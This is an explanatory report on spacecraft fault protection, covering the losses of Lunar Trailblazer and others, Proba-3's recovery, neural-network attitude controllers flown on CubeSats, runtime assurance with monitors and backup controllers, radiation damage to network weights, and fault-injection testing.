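Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA orbiter designed to map water on the Moon. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) led the mission and JPL managed it. It launched on 26 February 2025, and operators lost contact with it the next day at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time.

Melito (2025), in *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*, gives the sequence of faults, which the following table condenses.

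| What happened | Cause |
|---|---|
| Over-voltage protection fired | Its limit was too low; the voltage was normal |
| The main computer restarted and the signal vanished for about 12 minutes | Probably a reset of the power supply |
| The team discovered that the solar panels faced away from the Sun | A sign error in the values that safe mode used to point them |
| Over-voltage protection fired again, panel commands collided and the computer restarted | The same limit, plus a bug that left the safe-mode sequence running |
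| Over-voltage protection fired a third and a fourth time | The same limit |
| The signal vanished again | The power supply reset and opened all its switches, including the radio's |
| The radio came back with the wrong configuration | The software's record of the radio's state no longer matched the radio |
| The signal ended for good | The battery was almost empty |

A normal supply voltage triggered the first alarm because the limit for over-voltage protection, which guards the electronics when the voltage rises too high, was too low. A power specialist had worked out and documented the correct value before launch, but the correction never reached the final fault protection documents or the flight software.

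The sign error was in the commands to the panels, each of which turned on a motorised joint. In ground tests, a positive angle turned the joint clockwise, as its documentation specified. The software that calculated the commands defined the joint's axis in the opposite direction, so its positive angles meant counter-clockwise. As a result, commands meant to face the panels towards the Sun turned them away.

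The ground team corrected the pointing error, but not in the permanent memory that the computer read after a reset. The false over-voltage alarms kept causing resets, and each reset turned the panels away again.

The responses also interfered with each other. The over-voltage response contained a command to stop the safe-mode sequence, but it was incompatible with the flight software, so both sequences kept running and sent conflicting instructions to the panels. Melito's board criticises the design for having two parallel authorities for safing, whereas Hera has only one. Lockheed Martin had not examined what would happen when several sequences ran at once.

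The restarts eventually reached what the board calls the "reboot dead-end limit", one of the root causes it lists. Like JPL's self-disabling responses, such a limit can stop an endless cycle of resets, but it does not remove their cause.

For about four hours near the end, operators could detect the spacecraft's radio signal. They had prepared commands to turn the panels to the Sun and files to correct both safe mode and the voltage limit, but the misconfigured radio accepted no commands and sent no telemetry. The radio started correctly on the third restart, but within five minutes the battery was too low to power it. Operators listened until July and did not hear from the spacecraft again.

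### What the testing and staffing missed

A test of the complete chain, from the final flight software to the moving panels, should have caught the sign error before launch. The project had listed this test as mandatory, but Lockheed Martin ran its version without the final software and commands. Someone noticed that the two panels turned in opposite directions and reported it, but the team closed the report with a note that the command software would account for the difference. Shortly before shipping the spacecraft, engineers loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened test, but by then they could no longer move the panels.

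Ground tests had also shown the power supply resetting itself. The team wrote four problem reports on this, and two of the problems recurred in flight. The team's power specialist realised that the commercial unit did not suit the mission well, but there was no time to replace it before launch, so the project worked around it. Lockheed Martin accepted 11 remaining risks at its final readiness review.

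Staff shortages made each of these problems harder to catch. The project had no chief engineer for two years and no software lead for a long time, and by late 2024 nobody at Lockheed Martin worked on it full time. The project planned three shifts after launch but lacked the people to fill them, and some staff worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. Students filled many console positions. The on-call specialists were absent when the signal was lost and came online between about 6 and 8 am.

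There was no formal team for responding to anomalies, and nobody was clearly in charge when the trouble started. The operators from JPL and Caltech had no list of the spacecraft's commands, and the flight software was a "black box" to them. According to Melito, having a power specialist check the battery's charge before the signal vanished "would have raised a serious flag".

The board concludes that the team could have recovered from any one of the problems, given enough time. Together, the problems left too little time, because the battery drained while the team dealt with the resets.

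### Proba-3's blocked safe mode

Proba-3's Coronagraph spacecraft was harmed because an automatic response, the switch to safe mode, did not start. The Coronagraph photographs the Sun's faint outer atmosphere while its partner, the Occulter, blocks the Sun's disc. According to ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026), an anomaly during the weekend of 14–15 February set off a chain reaction that made the Coronagraph gradually lose its attitude and prevented it from entering safe mode.

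The spacecraft's solar panel was out of the Sun, so the battery drained quickly. The spacecraft then entered survival mode, which saved energy by running only minimal electronics and sending no data. Operators therefore had no telemetry when they needed to know what had gone wrong.

The spacecraft also drifted away from its partner. They were about 4 kilometres apart and not flying in formation, so the drift posed no immediate risk of collision. If they had been at their usual working distance, the Occulter might have had to move to avoid a partner that could not steer or communicate.

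The team could not command the Coronagraph while it had no power, so it first had to find out how the spacecraft was moving. If operators could predict when the solar panel would face the Sun, they could send commands when the receiver might have power. Ground telescopes and radar tracked the spacecraft, and its brightness rose and fell in a regular pattern, which suggested a slow spin. Redwire, which assembled the two spacecraft, says the team tested at least four theories without success before these measurements helped it work out the rotation.

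On 18 March, after 32 days, an ESA station in Spain received telemetry from the spacecraft. ESA's director general said the team had seen that some sunlight was reaching the panel and used that small amount of power to make contact, GMA Network reported. By the next day, ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) described the spacecraft as stable and in safe mode, with its panel facing the Sun.

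The fuel tank had half frozen and the equipment needed time to warm up, so the team waited before using the thrusters. By 1 April the team had switched the spacecraft from safe mode to manual control, and it later loaded new software on both spacecraft. They flew in formation again in early June. A picture of the Sun taken on 4 June showed that the main instrument was undamaged, according to ESA (2026).

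A software fault caused the failure. *Science operations about to resume on Europe’s two-satellite Proba-3 space telescope*, by Zimmerman, quotes mission manager Damien Galano, who said that an operation performed in February had triggered the chain of events. After "patching the root cause in the software", the team repeated the operation without trouble. This repeat is stronger evidence that the repair works than a software review alone, because it tested the repair under the conditions that had triggered the failure.

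The team was also lucky that the spin brought the panel into sunlight. Otherwise the receiver would have had no power, however well the team understood the fault.

### Wrong settings, flawed logic and missing checks

Investigators' lists of causes mix three kinds of problem that need different remedies. People can enter a wrong value, which better checking could catch. The automatic response can be badly designed and do harm even with correct values. The spacecraft can also lack an automatic check that would reveal the problem in time. The three lost spacecraft had all of these problems.

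| Spacecraft | Wrong settings | Flawed response logic | Missing checks or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Minus signs in the thruster table; untuned star tracker | No time limit on rejecting the star tracker | No alarm from the Sun sensors or from missed star tracker updates |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Upload to the wrong memory addresses | A hot battery always counted as overcharged | No check that the emergency attitude was thermally safe |
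| Lunar Trailblazer | Voltage limit too low; sign error in panel pointing | Two safing authorities; an abort command that did not work | The project had dropped some fault protection and telemetry |

The Proba-3 case is harder to classify. It fits flawed logic best, because the root cause was in the software and blocked a response. Survival mode also left the solar panel pointing away from the Sun, which suggests a missing recovery function, though a spacecraft with an almost empty battery may not have enough power to turn itself.

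All three losses required wrong settings. Hitomi's last safe mode would probably have worked with correct thruster settings, because it switched to spare equipment and used the Sun sensors that the earlier checks had left out. Mars Global Surveyor's panel would not have hit its stop if the memory address had been right. Lunar Trailblazer would have had fewer resets with the right voltage limit, and ground controllers' correction of the panels might have lasted.

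Several of these errors were also hard to notice because the spacecraft rarely used the affected settings. Hitomi flew with its faulty thruster table for 27 days, and Mars Global Surveyor with its corrupted values for five months. A wrong setting for emergencies may have no visible effect until an emergency occurs, when the satellite has the least power and time to spare.

In all three losses, errors in the numbers people had entered became fatal because the software kept repeating a harmful action even as it made matters worse. Hitomi's thrusters kept firing while the spin grew, Mars Global Surveyor's software stopped the charge on every orbit, and Lunar Trailblazer's resets kept restoring the bad panel angle. A limit on how long a response may run, like STEREO's limit on thruster firings, would help in some of these cases.

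Some of the remedies call for more autonomy. Hours before Hitomi's thrusters fired, when nobody was reading its telemetry, an automatic Sun sensor check could have saved the spacecraft. After the loss, JAXA recommended that when star tracker data are unavailable, its spacecraft use independent measurements, such as Sun sensor output or solar panel power, to detect a wrong attitude and enter safe mode. JAXA planned for SLATS, a later low-flying satellite, to use panel power to help find the Sun. A similar check might have let Lunar Trailblazer's software detect that its panels were turning the wrong way.

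Each added check can also raise false alarms, which is why Hitomi's designers left out the one based on Sun sensors. The satellite was lost after a fault went undetected, so in hindsight they gave too much weight to false alarms, which would only have taken up some observing time.

None of the three reports on the losses mentions machine learning. Fixed rules were enough to produce all these failures, so keeping learned software away from a spacecraft's controls does not by itself prevent this kind of accident.

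### Why the successes are harder to find

Four cases cannot show how often automatic responses harm spacecraft, because investigators write long reports about losses and seldom write about responses that worked. If automatic responses started 1,000 times across many missions and did serious harm 4 times, the true harm rate would be 0.4 percent. But if public reports covered all 4 harmful cases and only 10 of the other 996, the harm rate among reported cases would be 29 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but the safe modes of Jason-1 and the resets that STEREO Ahead survived are far less well known than the loss of Hitomi.

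The same bias affects the lists of causes. Review boards search for errors after a loss, while similar errors on healthy spacecraft may go unnoticed. Melito's board found that Janus, another Lockheed Martin spacecraft, had the same wrong axis definition for its panels. NASA had cancelled Janus and put it into storage, so the error did no harm. Nobody knows how many working satellites carry a wrong emergency setting that they have not yet needed.

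The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo recently reached safety by itself. On 21 November 2026, it fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. According to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*, controllers regained the signal after a planned break in contact and saw that the burn had ended early and the spacecraft was in safe mode. It was in a stable orbit, and the team traced the problem to a software fault. WinFuture's *BepiColombo meldet Probleme* (2026) places the fault between attitude control and propulsion.

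Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, reports that the burn should have lasted 37 minutes and that it achieved about 77 percent of the planned change in speed. Safe mode kept the spacecraft recoverable, which Hitomi's safe mode did not. BepiColombo also approached Mercury more slowly than most probes approach a planet, which probably made the shortened burn easier to survive.

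If safe mode stopped the engine, it also caused part of the shortfall. If BepiColombo had been approaching faster, stopping early could have prevented it from entering orbit. The spacecraft still has more burns to make, and its flight dynamics team plans each one from the results of the earlier ones. In late November, the separation of its two science orbiters was still scheduled for 9 December.

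## Learned controllers and the limits placed around them

Since October 2025, neural networks have steered a few small satellites in orbit, for minutes at a time and usually with ordinary software able to stop them. These flights tested pointing, not fault recovery. Learned systems that would diagnose a fault and choose the response are still limited to plans, simulations and laboratory tests.

### What has flown

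The earliest successful test took place on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German CubeSat. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe training its controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score rose when the simulated satellite approached its target attitude and fell when it turned too fast. The last round of training alone took a billion steps, equal to almost 32 years of control at one command per second. The finished network takes in 39 numbers, including the attitude error and the wheel speeds, and outputs a torque command for each of the three reaction wheels.

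On 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station, the network turned InnoCube to within 1 degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds. It held that attitude for more than four and a half minutes. Later, the satellite could run command lists unsupervised, and the team limited each of these experiments to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons.

In two such experiments in December, a retrained network reached the target in all 13 manoeuvres, taking between 44 and 124 seconds. InnoCube's ordinary controller reached it in only 5 of 13 similar manoeuvres. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison overstates the network's advantage. The ordinary controller's strictest task was to point within 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned it after launch. The attitude readings also came from gyroscopes alone, so if the bias estimate was slightly wrong, the satellite would have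 drifted off target while the recorded error stayed small. Hitomi's failure began in roughly the same way.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced a similar test on 28 July 2026. According to AFRL (2026), a network trained by reinforcement learning controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The announcement gives no pointing errors. It describes a "watchdog" that detects when the network approaches situations nobody has verified, and "guardrails" that intervene when the satellite nears a safety boundary. Both ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded but left the network in control. The flight could therefore test the two systems' decisions, but not whether they can take over a moving satellite.

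On a third CubeSat, described in *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), the network had less authority and was used to find the Moon in images from a thermal camera. Ordinary software smoothed the Moon's estimated position over time and passed it to the existing attitude control, which turned the satellite. The team trained the network partly in orbit, which took about 13 minutes and used 40 images labelled by people on the ground. The labels were a 172-kilobyte upload, whereas a new set of network weights would have been 6.5 megabytes.

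Stable tracking took the team seven attempts over two months. The code crashed in the first, the smoothing filter diverged in the second, and the satellite kept overshooting in the next three. In the last two, in January 2026, the error averaged 7 and 14 pixels over three minutes.

Much of the trouble came from ordinary settings around the network. By mistake, the control gain was 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off-centre, the software commanded a turn of 20. The camera also queued up to four images at one per second, so the software was reacting to old pictures. A simplified calculation shows why a lower gain helped. If each command takes effect at once but uses the previous image, the error follows this rule:

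next error = present error − gain × previous error

With a gain of 1, an error of 10 pixels oscillates indefinitely (10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on), but with a gain of 0.5 it shrinks towards zero (10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on). The team chose a gain of 0.5 and a queue of one image.

| Satellite | Duration | What the network controlled | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | Up to 15 minutes per unsupervised experiment | Reaction wheels | A monitor switches the controller off and the satellite idles | 13 of 13 manoeuvres settled within 1 degree |
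| AFRL's CubeSat | Within one orbit | Orientation | Backup not named; guardrails in shadow mode | Success reported without figures |
| Moon-tracking CubeSat | Payload usually on for under an hour | Target position for the attitude control | Power cut-off for the payload; safe mode | Last 2 of 7 runs stable |

Companies are flying such software too. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports a test by two US firms aboard a satellite in low orbit. Comparing this test with the three flights in the table would require knowing whether the "AI pilot" steered the satellite or only gave advice, and what backup could take over.

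### Plans for learned fault recovery

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich plans to go much further on its SeRANIS mission, where its AI4FDIR system would run the whole health management loop on board. The system would predict faults and detect anomalies in the telemetry, trace each one to a source by explaining the prediction, and select a preventive or recovery action based on the spacecraft's state and upcoming events in its orbit. The university has described the architecture and made a preliminary choice of methods, but this does not yet establish how often the system would act correctly.

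In this design, recovery depends on the quality of the explanation, which was the weak point when Capelli and colleagues tried to identify the affected reaction wheel.

A separate ESA-funded project, led by the German manufacturer OHB, is also called AI4FDIR. It aims for a tenfold cut in both outage time and the time to restore service on telecommunications satellites, according to *AI4FDIR*, a page by research partner fortiss. The partners plan to validate the system on simulators and on real processors connected to simulated equipment.

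OHB also worked with the Italian company SATE on an earlier study. ESA's *AI-based On-board Reconfigurable FDIR and Lifetime Prediction for Constellations* (2025) reports that the study demonstrated the feasibility and benefits of new approaches to on-board fault management, some of which SATE already used in other industries. ESA classes the work as early technology development, so it is not evidence that operators can rely on such a system.

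### Agents that diagnose and propose

A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would benefit greatly from handling faults on its own. Its battery would limit its life, and it could communicate with Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours, so a few days in safe mode might use up much of the mission. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) presents a control system for such a lander, built around large language models and tested on a robotic arm at JPL.

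One language model reasons about telemetry, and another interprets camera images and helps choose where to dig. A conventional controller then carries out the tasks. A separate program called MONSID finds hardware faults by model-based diagnosis, the approach that Livingstone used in the 1990s, so the language models do not have to. Recovery may be a simple retry or restart, or it may involve recalibrating a damaged arm. A display called the Explanation Engine shows operators the system's reasoning and the faults it has detected.

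This arrangement limits the damage from a language model's bad diagnosis, but the model could still propose a harmful action after a correct diagnosis. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that the agent that proposes an action should not also authorise it. Its example involves an image-filtering network rather than a broken spacecraft. A satellite photographs a disaster area but can send down only a tenth of its data, and the network chooses which pictures to send. If the network stops recognising flooded streets, it may discard the pictures that would reveal the error.

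The proposed system handles this in four steps:

1. Simple monitors detect an unusual change in the network's inputs or outputs.
2. The satellite saves extra pictures that the network did not choose, before anyone knows whether the network is at fault.
3. An AI agent examines the evidence with diagnostic tools and proposes what to do.
4. A separate layer of fixed rules decides whether the satellite may do it.

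The fixed rules allow adjustments that people approved beforehand, within set limits on resources and time. They also control every irreversible data deletion and activation of a new network. In a case study with disaster images, the system delivered 14.3 percent more of the critical images than a rule-based alternative with the same downlink budget. That figure measures the whole design, not how many bad proposals the rules would stop.

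The same split would suit fault recovery. An agent could propose disconnecting a battery, and a fixed rule could block the command unless the spare was fully charged. But if both relied on the same faulty voltage sensor, the rule would allow the agent's mistake. To check the agent independently, the rule needs its own measurements as well as separate software.

### Conditions missing from the training

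Neural networks usually do well on situations that lie between their training examples but can fail badly outside that range. To widen the range, Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite in each training run, changing its moments of inertia by up to 15 percent and starting it with random rotations of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis.

The real satellite still differed from the simulation. Its wheel speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute even though the wheels were behaving normally. A wheel could also be unresponsive to commands for several seconds near zero speed, and for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. None of this had occurred in the network's training. The network nevertheless reached the target, though a stuck wheel delayed it at least once.

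This is good evidence that the network tolerates small surprises, in a task where half a minute's delay did no harm. A permanent wheel failure is a larger surprise, and a health management system has to handle faults of that kind. ESA lists as one problem for learned fault management that a satellite's operating contexts "may not all be tested or simulated".

AFRL's watchdog is meant to address this problem by detecting unfamiliar situations before a bad result occurs. But it needs a definition of "unfamiliar", so it has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as the learned anomaly detectors.

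### Weights altered by radiation

A network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and a charged particle can flip the bits that hold them. In the usual eight-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 4, which hardly matters, but flipping the first bit changes it to −123. The network keeps running and producing commands, so a watchdog timer does not restart it.

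One remedy for corrupted weights is to reload a clean copy at intervals, known as scrubbing. Another is an error-correcting code called SECDED, which stores extra bits so that the memory can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. SECDED can fail when a single particle flips several neighbouring bits.

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, measured a different kind of protection, which repairs weights without a spare copy. During training, they push each row of weights towards a pattern that software can rebuild from at most 32 cosine waves. When the network runs, the software compares each row with its rebuilt version. A weight far from the pattern, such as −123 among small numbers, is probably damaged, so the software rebuilds the row again with that weight largely left out and replaces it with the new value.

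Tests of the method simulated strikes by flipping bits in software. About a third of the strikes flipped more than one bit, and the largest could flip 256. On six tasks in which a network estimates a number, the tests measured how much longer the satellite could wait between scrubs before the error grew too large.

| Permitted rise in error | Repair method | SECDED |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.04 times as long | 1.62 times as long |
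| 50 percent | 1.96 times as long | 1.07 times as long |

If a network needed a clean copy every 10 days to keep the rise below 5 percent, the repair would extend that to about 20 days in the median case, and SECDED to about 16. This is a useful gain, but the satellite still needs the clean copy. The simulation also left out some targets that a real particle could hit, such as the scaling factors stored with the weights and the intermediate results of each calculation. A weight that changes only slightly may not stand out enough for the software to repair it.

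There is little evidence from orbit. Lupu and colleagues checked every file on the Moon-tracking satellite's drive six and twelve months after launch and found no corruption. But the drive had been on for only about 45 hours in that year, and radiation is fairly mild at 500 kilometres. They did not test the graphics processor's calculations in orbit.

### Reasons that engineers cannot inspect

InnoCube's two controllers show how much harder a network is to examine than a formula. In simplified form, the ordinary controller computes each wheel command as:

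wheel command = −670 × attitude error − 2,500 × rotation rate

An engineer can read this line and predict what it will do. If the satellite overshoots its target, the second number is probably too small compared with the first. The network's command, by contrast, depends on about 11,000 numbers, none of which represents overshoot on its own. Engineers can test the network on as many cases as they like, but even after a thousand good results they cannot be sure what it will do in the next case.

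Repairs to a neural network are also harder to confirm than repairs to ordinary software. Engineers can patch one fault in ordinary software, as on Proba-3, and leave the rest unchanged. If a network fails in one situation, they can add that situation to the training data and retrain it, but retraining changes many weights at once and may alter the network's behaviour in other situations.

A language model can write down a reason for its choice, which helps an operator spot obvious errors, such as a reference to the wrong sensor. This explanation is weaker evidence than a readable rule, because it may be plausible without describing the calculation that produced the action.

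### Runtime assurance

Engineers who cannot fully check a controller can check a simpler system built around it. Runtime assurance does this with four parts, and InnoCube's version, which Djebko and colleagues call the Safety Cage, has all of them:

- **Safe set.** Engineers define which states of the satellite are acceptable. On InnoCube, the rotation had to stay below 20 degrees per second on each axis, because a faster spin could bend the antennas and disturb the radio link.
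- **Monitor.** A separate program compares the telemetry with these limits while the network runs. It does not need to know how the network works.
- **Backup controller.** This is a simple behaviour that engineers trust to keep the satellite safe. On InnoCube, the backup sends no commands at all, and the wheels switch off after a set time.
- **Switching rule.** If a measurement exceeds its limit, the software disables the network. Only an operator can start it again.

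Doing nothing is a safe backup on InnoCube because solar panels cover all four long sides, so the satellite collects enough power even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on one side would need a backup that can find the Sun.

InnoCube's software also capped the wheel speeds, which limited how much momentum the network could store in them. Based on the published inertia figures, a wheel at its cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute could turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite turns more easily around its long axis, where the cap of 700 revolutions per minute allowed about 24 degrees per second. That exceeds the limit of 20, so the cap alone could not guarantee safety on this axis. The original cap of 500 would have allowed about 17.

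An uploaded network file might crash the attitude software, so the satellite never loads one automatically. This ensures that a bad file cannot stop the software from restarting.

The retrained network never triggered the Safety Cage in flight. This is a good sign for the network, but it means these manoeuvres did not test the takeover.

### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until the satellite reaches the edge of the safe set may act too late. Engineers therefore define a margin, written h(x), that depends on the satellite's state x. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast it may shrink:

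dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x), where α is a positive constant

The closer the satellite comes to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all. If α is 2 per hour, the margin may shrink by up to 100 units an hour when it is 50 units, and by up to 50 units an hour when it is 25. A satellite that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves the set.

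The software can enforce this condition in two ways. When the network's command would break the condition, the software can hand control to the backup or replace the command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. Replacement interrupts the network less, but it needs a model that predicts how each command will change the margin.

### A battery example

Suppose a satellite's battery must stay above 60 watt-hours. In the worst case, the satellite draws 100 watts and its panels supply nothing. The backup controller needs up to 45 minutes to get the panels into sunlight, including a margin for late detection and time in the Earth's shadow.

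Energy used during recovery = 100 watts × 0.75 hours = 75 watt-hours

Takeover level = 60 + 75 = 135 watt-hours

The backup must therefore take over when the charge falls to 135 watt-hours. A monitor that checked only the 60 watt-hour limit would not trigger the backup at 61 watt-hours, which would leave it only 36 seconds to act.

To write this as a barrier, the margin has to include the time that the backup still needs:

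h = E − 60 − 100 × T

Here E is the charge in watt-hours and T is the remaining recovery time in hours. Before the backup starts, T is 0.75, so h = E − 135. If α is 2 per hour, the network may drain the battery at 100 watts while the charge is at least 185 watt-hours, at 50 watts while it is at least 160, and not at all at 135.

Once the backup takes over, the charge keeps falling, but so does the time left. After 20 minutes, about 102 watt-hours remain, and the backup will use about 42 more over the 25 minutes it still needs. The margin is 102 − 60 − 42 = 0, so the satellite is still at the safety limit but has not crossed it. At 45 minutes, the charge reaches 60 and the panels begin to supply power.

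This protection reserves 135 watt-hours of a 200 watt-hour battery, leaving the network only 65. Suppose the software applies no barrier condition and just switches to the backup when the charge falls to 135 watt-hours. A 35-minute passage through the Earth's shadow at full load uses about 58 watt-hours, which leaves 142, so the network stays in control. After the battery has aged to 190 watt-hours, the same passage ends at 132, and the backup takes over on every orbit although nothing has failed.

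### When the sensor, the load model or the backup is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are right. The following table changes one of them at a time.

| Case | True charge at takeover | Energy needed for recovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 135 Wh | 75 Wh | Lowest charge is 60 Wh |
| Sensor reads 20 Wh too high | 115 Wh | 75 Wh | Charge falls to 40 Wh |
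| Load is 140 watts | 135 Wh | 105 Wh | Charge falls to 30 Wh |
| Recovery takes 90 minutes | 135 Wh | 150 Wh | Battery is flat after 81 minutes |

Satellites often estimate battery charge by adding up the current that flows in and out, so small sensor errors accumulate. If the current sensor is off by 0.1 amperes on a 28-volt supply, the estimate drifts by 2.8 watt-hours every hour and is off by 20 watt-hours after about seven hours. A reading that freezes at 150 watt-hours is worse, because the monitor never triggers. An estimate that is too low makes the backup take over too early, which interrupts the mission but leaves the battery safe.

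The load model can be wrong about how the load varies over time as well as its size. Before launch, Lupu and colleagues tested their computer's power supply with a long series of matrix multiplications, which drew more power on average than training the network would. When they ran the real training on a ground copy of the computer, it lost power after about 30 seconds. Training caused very short current spikes that the supply could not deliver, and the voltage dropped too low. The team fixed this by running the computer in a slower mode.

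A battery monitor would not have prevented that failure, since the charge could have been far above 135 watt-hours at the time. The safe set contained no limit on short spikes in current, and runtime assurance enforces only the limits that engineers thought to include.

If the backup is wrong, even a timely takeover can make matters worse, as it did on Hitomi. The backup may also work as designed but take over when the satellite is in a state it cannot handle. In the battery example, 45 minutes might be enough only if the satellite is rotating slowly. If the network has left it spinning fast, stopping the spin could take most of that time before the search for the Sun begins. The monitor therefore has to set limits on rotation as well as charge, so that the backup can recover from every state in which the network may still be in control.

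A wider margin cannot cover the sensor error, the 140-watt load and the 90-minute recovery together. The backup would have to take over at 60 + 20 + 210 = 290 watt-hours, but the battery holds only 200.

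## Verifying automatic responses

No margin can absorb every error at once, so engineers try to find errors before launch. They list what can fail, write requirements for each response, and then trigger the faults in simulations, on flight hardware and sometimes in orbit. Each of these test settings is more realistic than the last but slower and more expensive, so the most realistic tests cover the fewest cases.

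### From lists of failures to requirements

Verification usually starts with a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers list how each part of the spacecraft can fail, what would happen, which readings would reveal the failure and what could make up for the loss. For a satellite with four reaction wheels that can steer with any three, some entries might look like this.

| Failure | Effect | What reveals it | What makes up for it |
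|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel stops | Satellite drifts off target | Speed stays at zero despite commands | The other three wheels |
| Speed sensor freezes | Software miscalculates the wheel's momentum | Speed reading stays constant while commands change | An estimate based on the commands |
| Wheel runs at full torque | Satellite starts to spin | Wheel speed and rotation rate rise together | Cutting the wheel's power |

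*SAVOIR FDIR Handbook update* (Fontana, Girouart and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers use this list to design the FDIR functions. The readings that reveal a failure become monitors, and the substitutes become responses. Engineers then return to the list to check that each failure has the protection it needs.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from a feared event, such as a flat battery, and tracing back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the battery goes flat only if the satellite loses the Sun (probability 0.01 a year) and safe mode then fails to find it (probability 0.02). If these events are independent, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But normal mode and safe mode may read the same table of Sun sensor settings. If there is a 0.001 chance of an error in that table that defeats both modes, the risk rises to about 0.0012, six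 times as high. The engineers would then gain more from checking the table than from improving either mode.

Requirements put the results of this analysis in a form that can be tested. Each should name the fault and the limit, as in "after any one wheel stops, the panels must face the Sun before the charge falls below 60 watt-hours". "The satellite must survive a wheel failure" is too vague. Tests based on requirements have the same gaps as the requirements. Hitomi's requirements had little on safety, so tests that followed them had little chance of exposing the missing Sun sensor check.

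According to NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, engineers often add fault management only after designing the normal system. Tech Briefs reports that several missions ran far over budget and schedule while testing fault management.

NASA funded Qualtech Systems to start earlier, using HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine spacecraft that will study the solar wind. The company described the mission's subsystems and requirements in SysML v2, a modelling language for engineering designs. Its software translated this description into a model of failures, then used the model to generate failure analyses, fault trees and suggestions for where to put sensors. If the design changes, engineers can regenerate the documents instead of rewriting them by hand.

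The demonstration used early design information, and NASA's account does not compare the generated lists with lists that experts wrote by hand. The software also can't list a failure that nobody described in the model, such as a sign error in a settings table.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers cause or imitate a fault on purpose and observe the response. In a simulator they can freeze a gyroscope reading or hold a valve open. On real hardware they can disconnect a sensor or feed it a false signal.

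The simulated spacecraft has to react to the software's commands. If engineers test the response to a short circuit in the camera by replaying recorded telemetry, the software switches the camera off, but the recording still shows a high current. The software then treats the switch as failed and moves on to a stronger response. In a closed-loop test, the simulator lowers the current when the camera is switched off. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional testing often uses recorded data. Such tests show that software runs on the flight computer, but they don't show the effects of its decisions.

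Few projects can run every test on flight hardware. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how NASA divided the tests of Remote Agent, the software that included Livingstone and flew on the Deep Space 1 probe.

| Realism | Equipment | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Simulators written by the team, some faster than real time | About 200 planning problems, hundreds of likely failures and 20 scenarios for the whole system |
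| Medium | Flight-type processor with the mission's official simulators | The six most likely or most serious fault scenarios |
| High | Flight computer connected to spare flight hardware | Normal operation, plus checks that the software could not harm the spacecraft |

The low-realism tests exposed more than 800 bugs in six months by the team's count, while the six fault scenarios on the medium platform exposed none. This suggests that low-realism simulators find most logic errors. They are much weaker at finding mismatches between software and hardware, such as Lunar Trailblazer's sign error. That mission did not run an end-to-end test, which would probably have caught the error.

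### Why testing cannot be exhaustive

If a spacecraft has 200 possible faults, engineers can test each of them alone. Combinations are the problem:

- Pairs: 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900
- Triples: 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400

At one hour per test, all the pairs would take more than two years of continuous testing, and the triples would take 150 years. The Remote Agent team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic platforms. At that pace, the pairs alone would take about 153 years.

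Timing further increases the number of cases to test. A second fault may occur before the software detects the first, during the response to it, or an hour later. If engineers distinguish ten such moments and test both orders of each pair, the 19,900 pairs become 398,000 cases.

The number of failure cases grows quickly even in a very simple model. *Active Swarm Resiliency in the HelioSwarm Mission* (Joyner and Plice, 2023) considers the loss of any of the eight small satellites or of the instruments on the central satellite. It treats each as either working or failed, which gives 9 single failures and 72 double failures. The 72 must count each pair in both orders, since 9 items form only 36 pairs. If each loss can happen in any of the year's 26 two-week orbits, there are 36 × 26 × 26 = 24,336 double cases.

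The HelioSwarm team can calculate results for every pair because each case only requires working out where the satellites would be and how much data they could collect. Operators will use the results to decide whether to move a satellite into a gap. Testing flight software takes far longer per case, and real faults also include partial failures, which this model leaves out.

A common shortcut is to choose tests so that every pair of parameter values occurs together at least once. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs. The Remote Agent team found most of its planner's bugs with this method, but missed a problem that depended on three values at once: the time the ion engine took to start, the time until the next pictures, and the length of a turn. The team had also designed the tests on the assumption that turns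 took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

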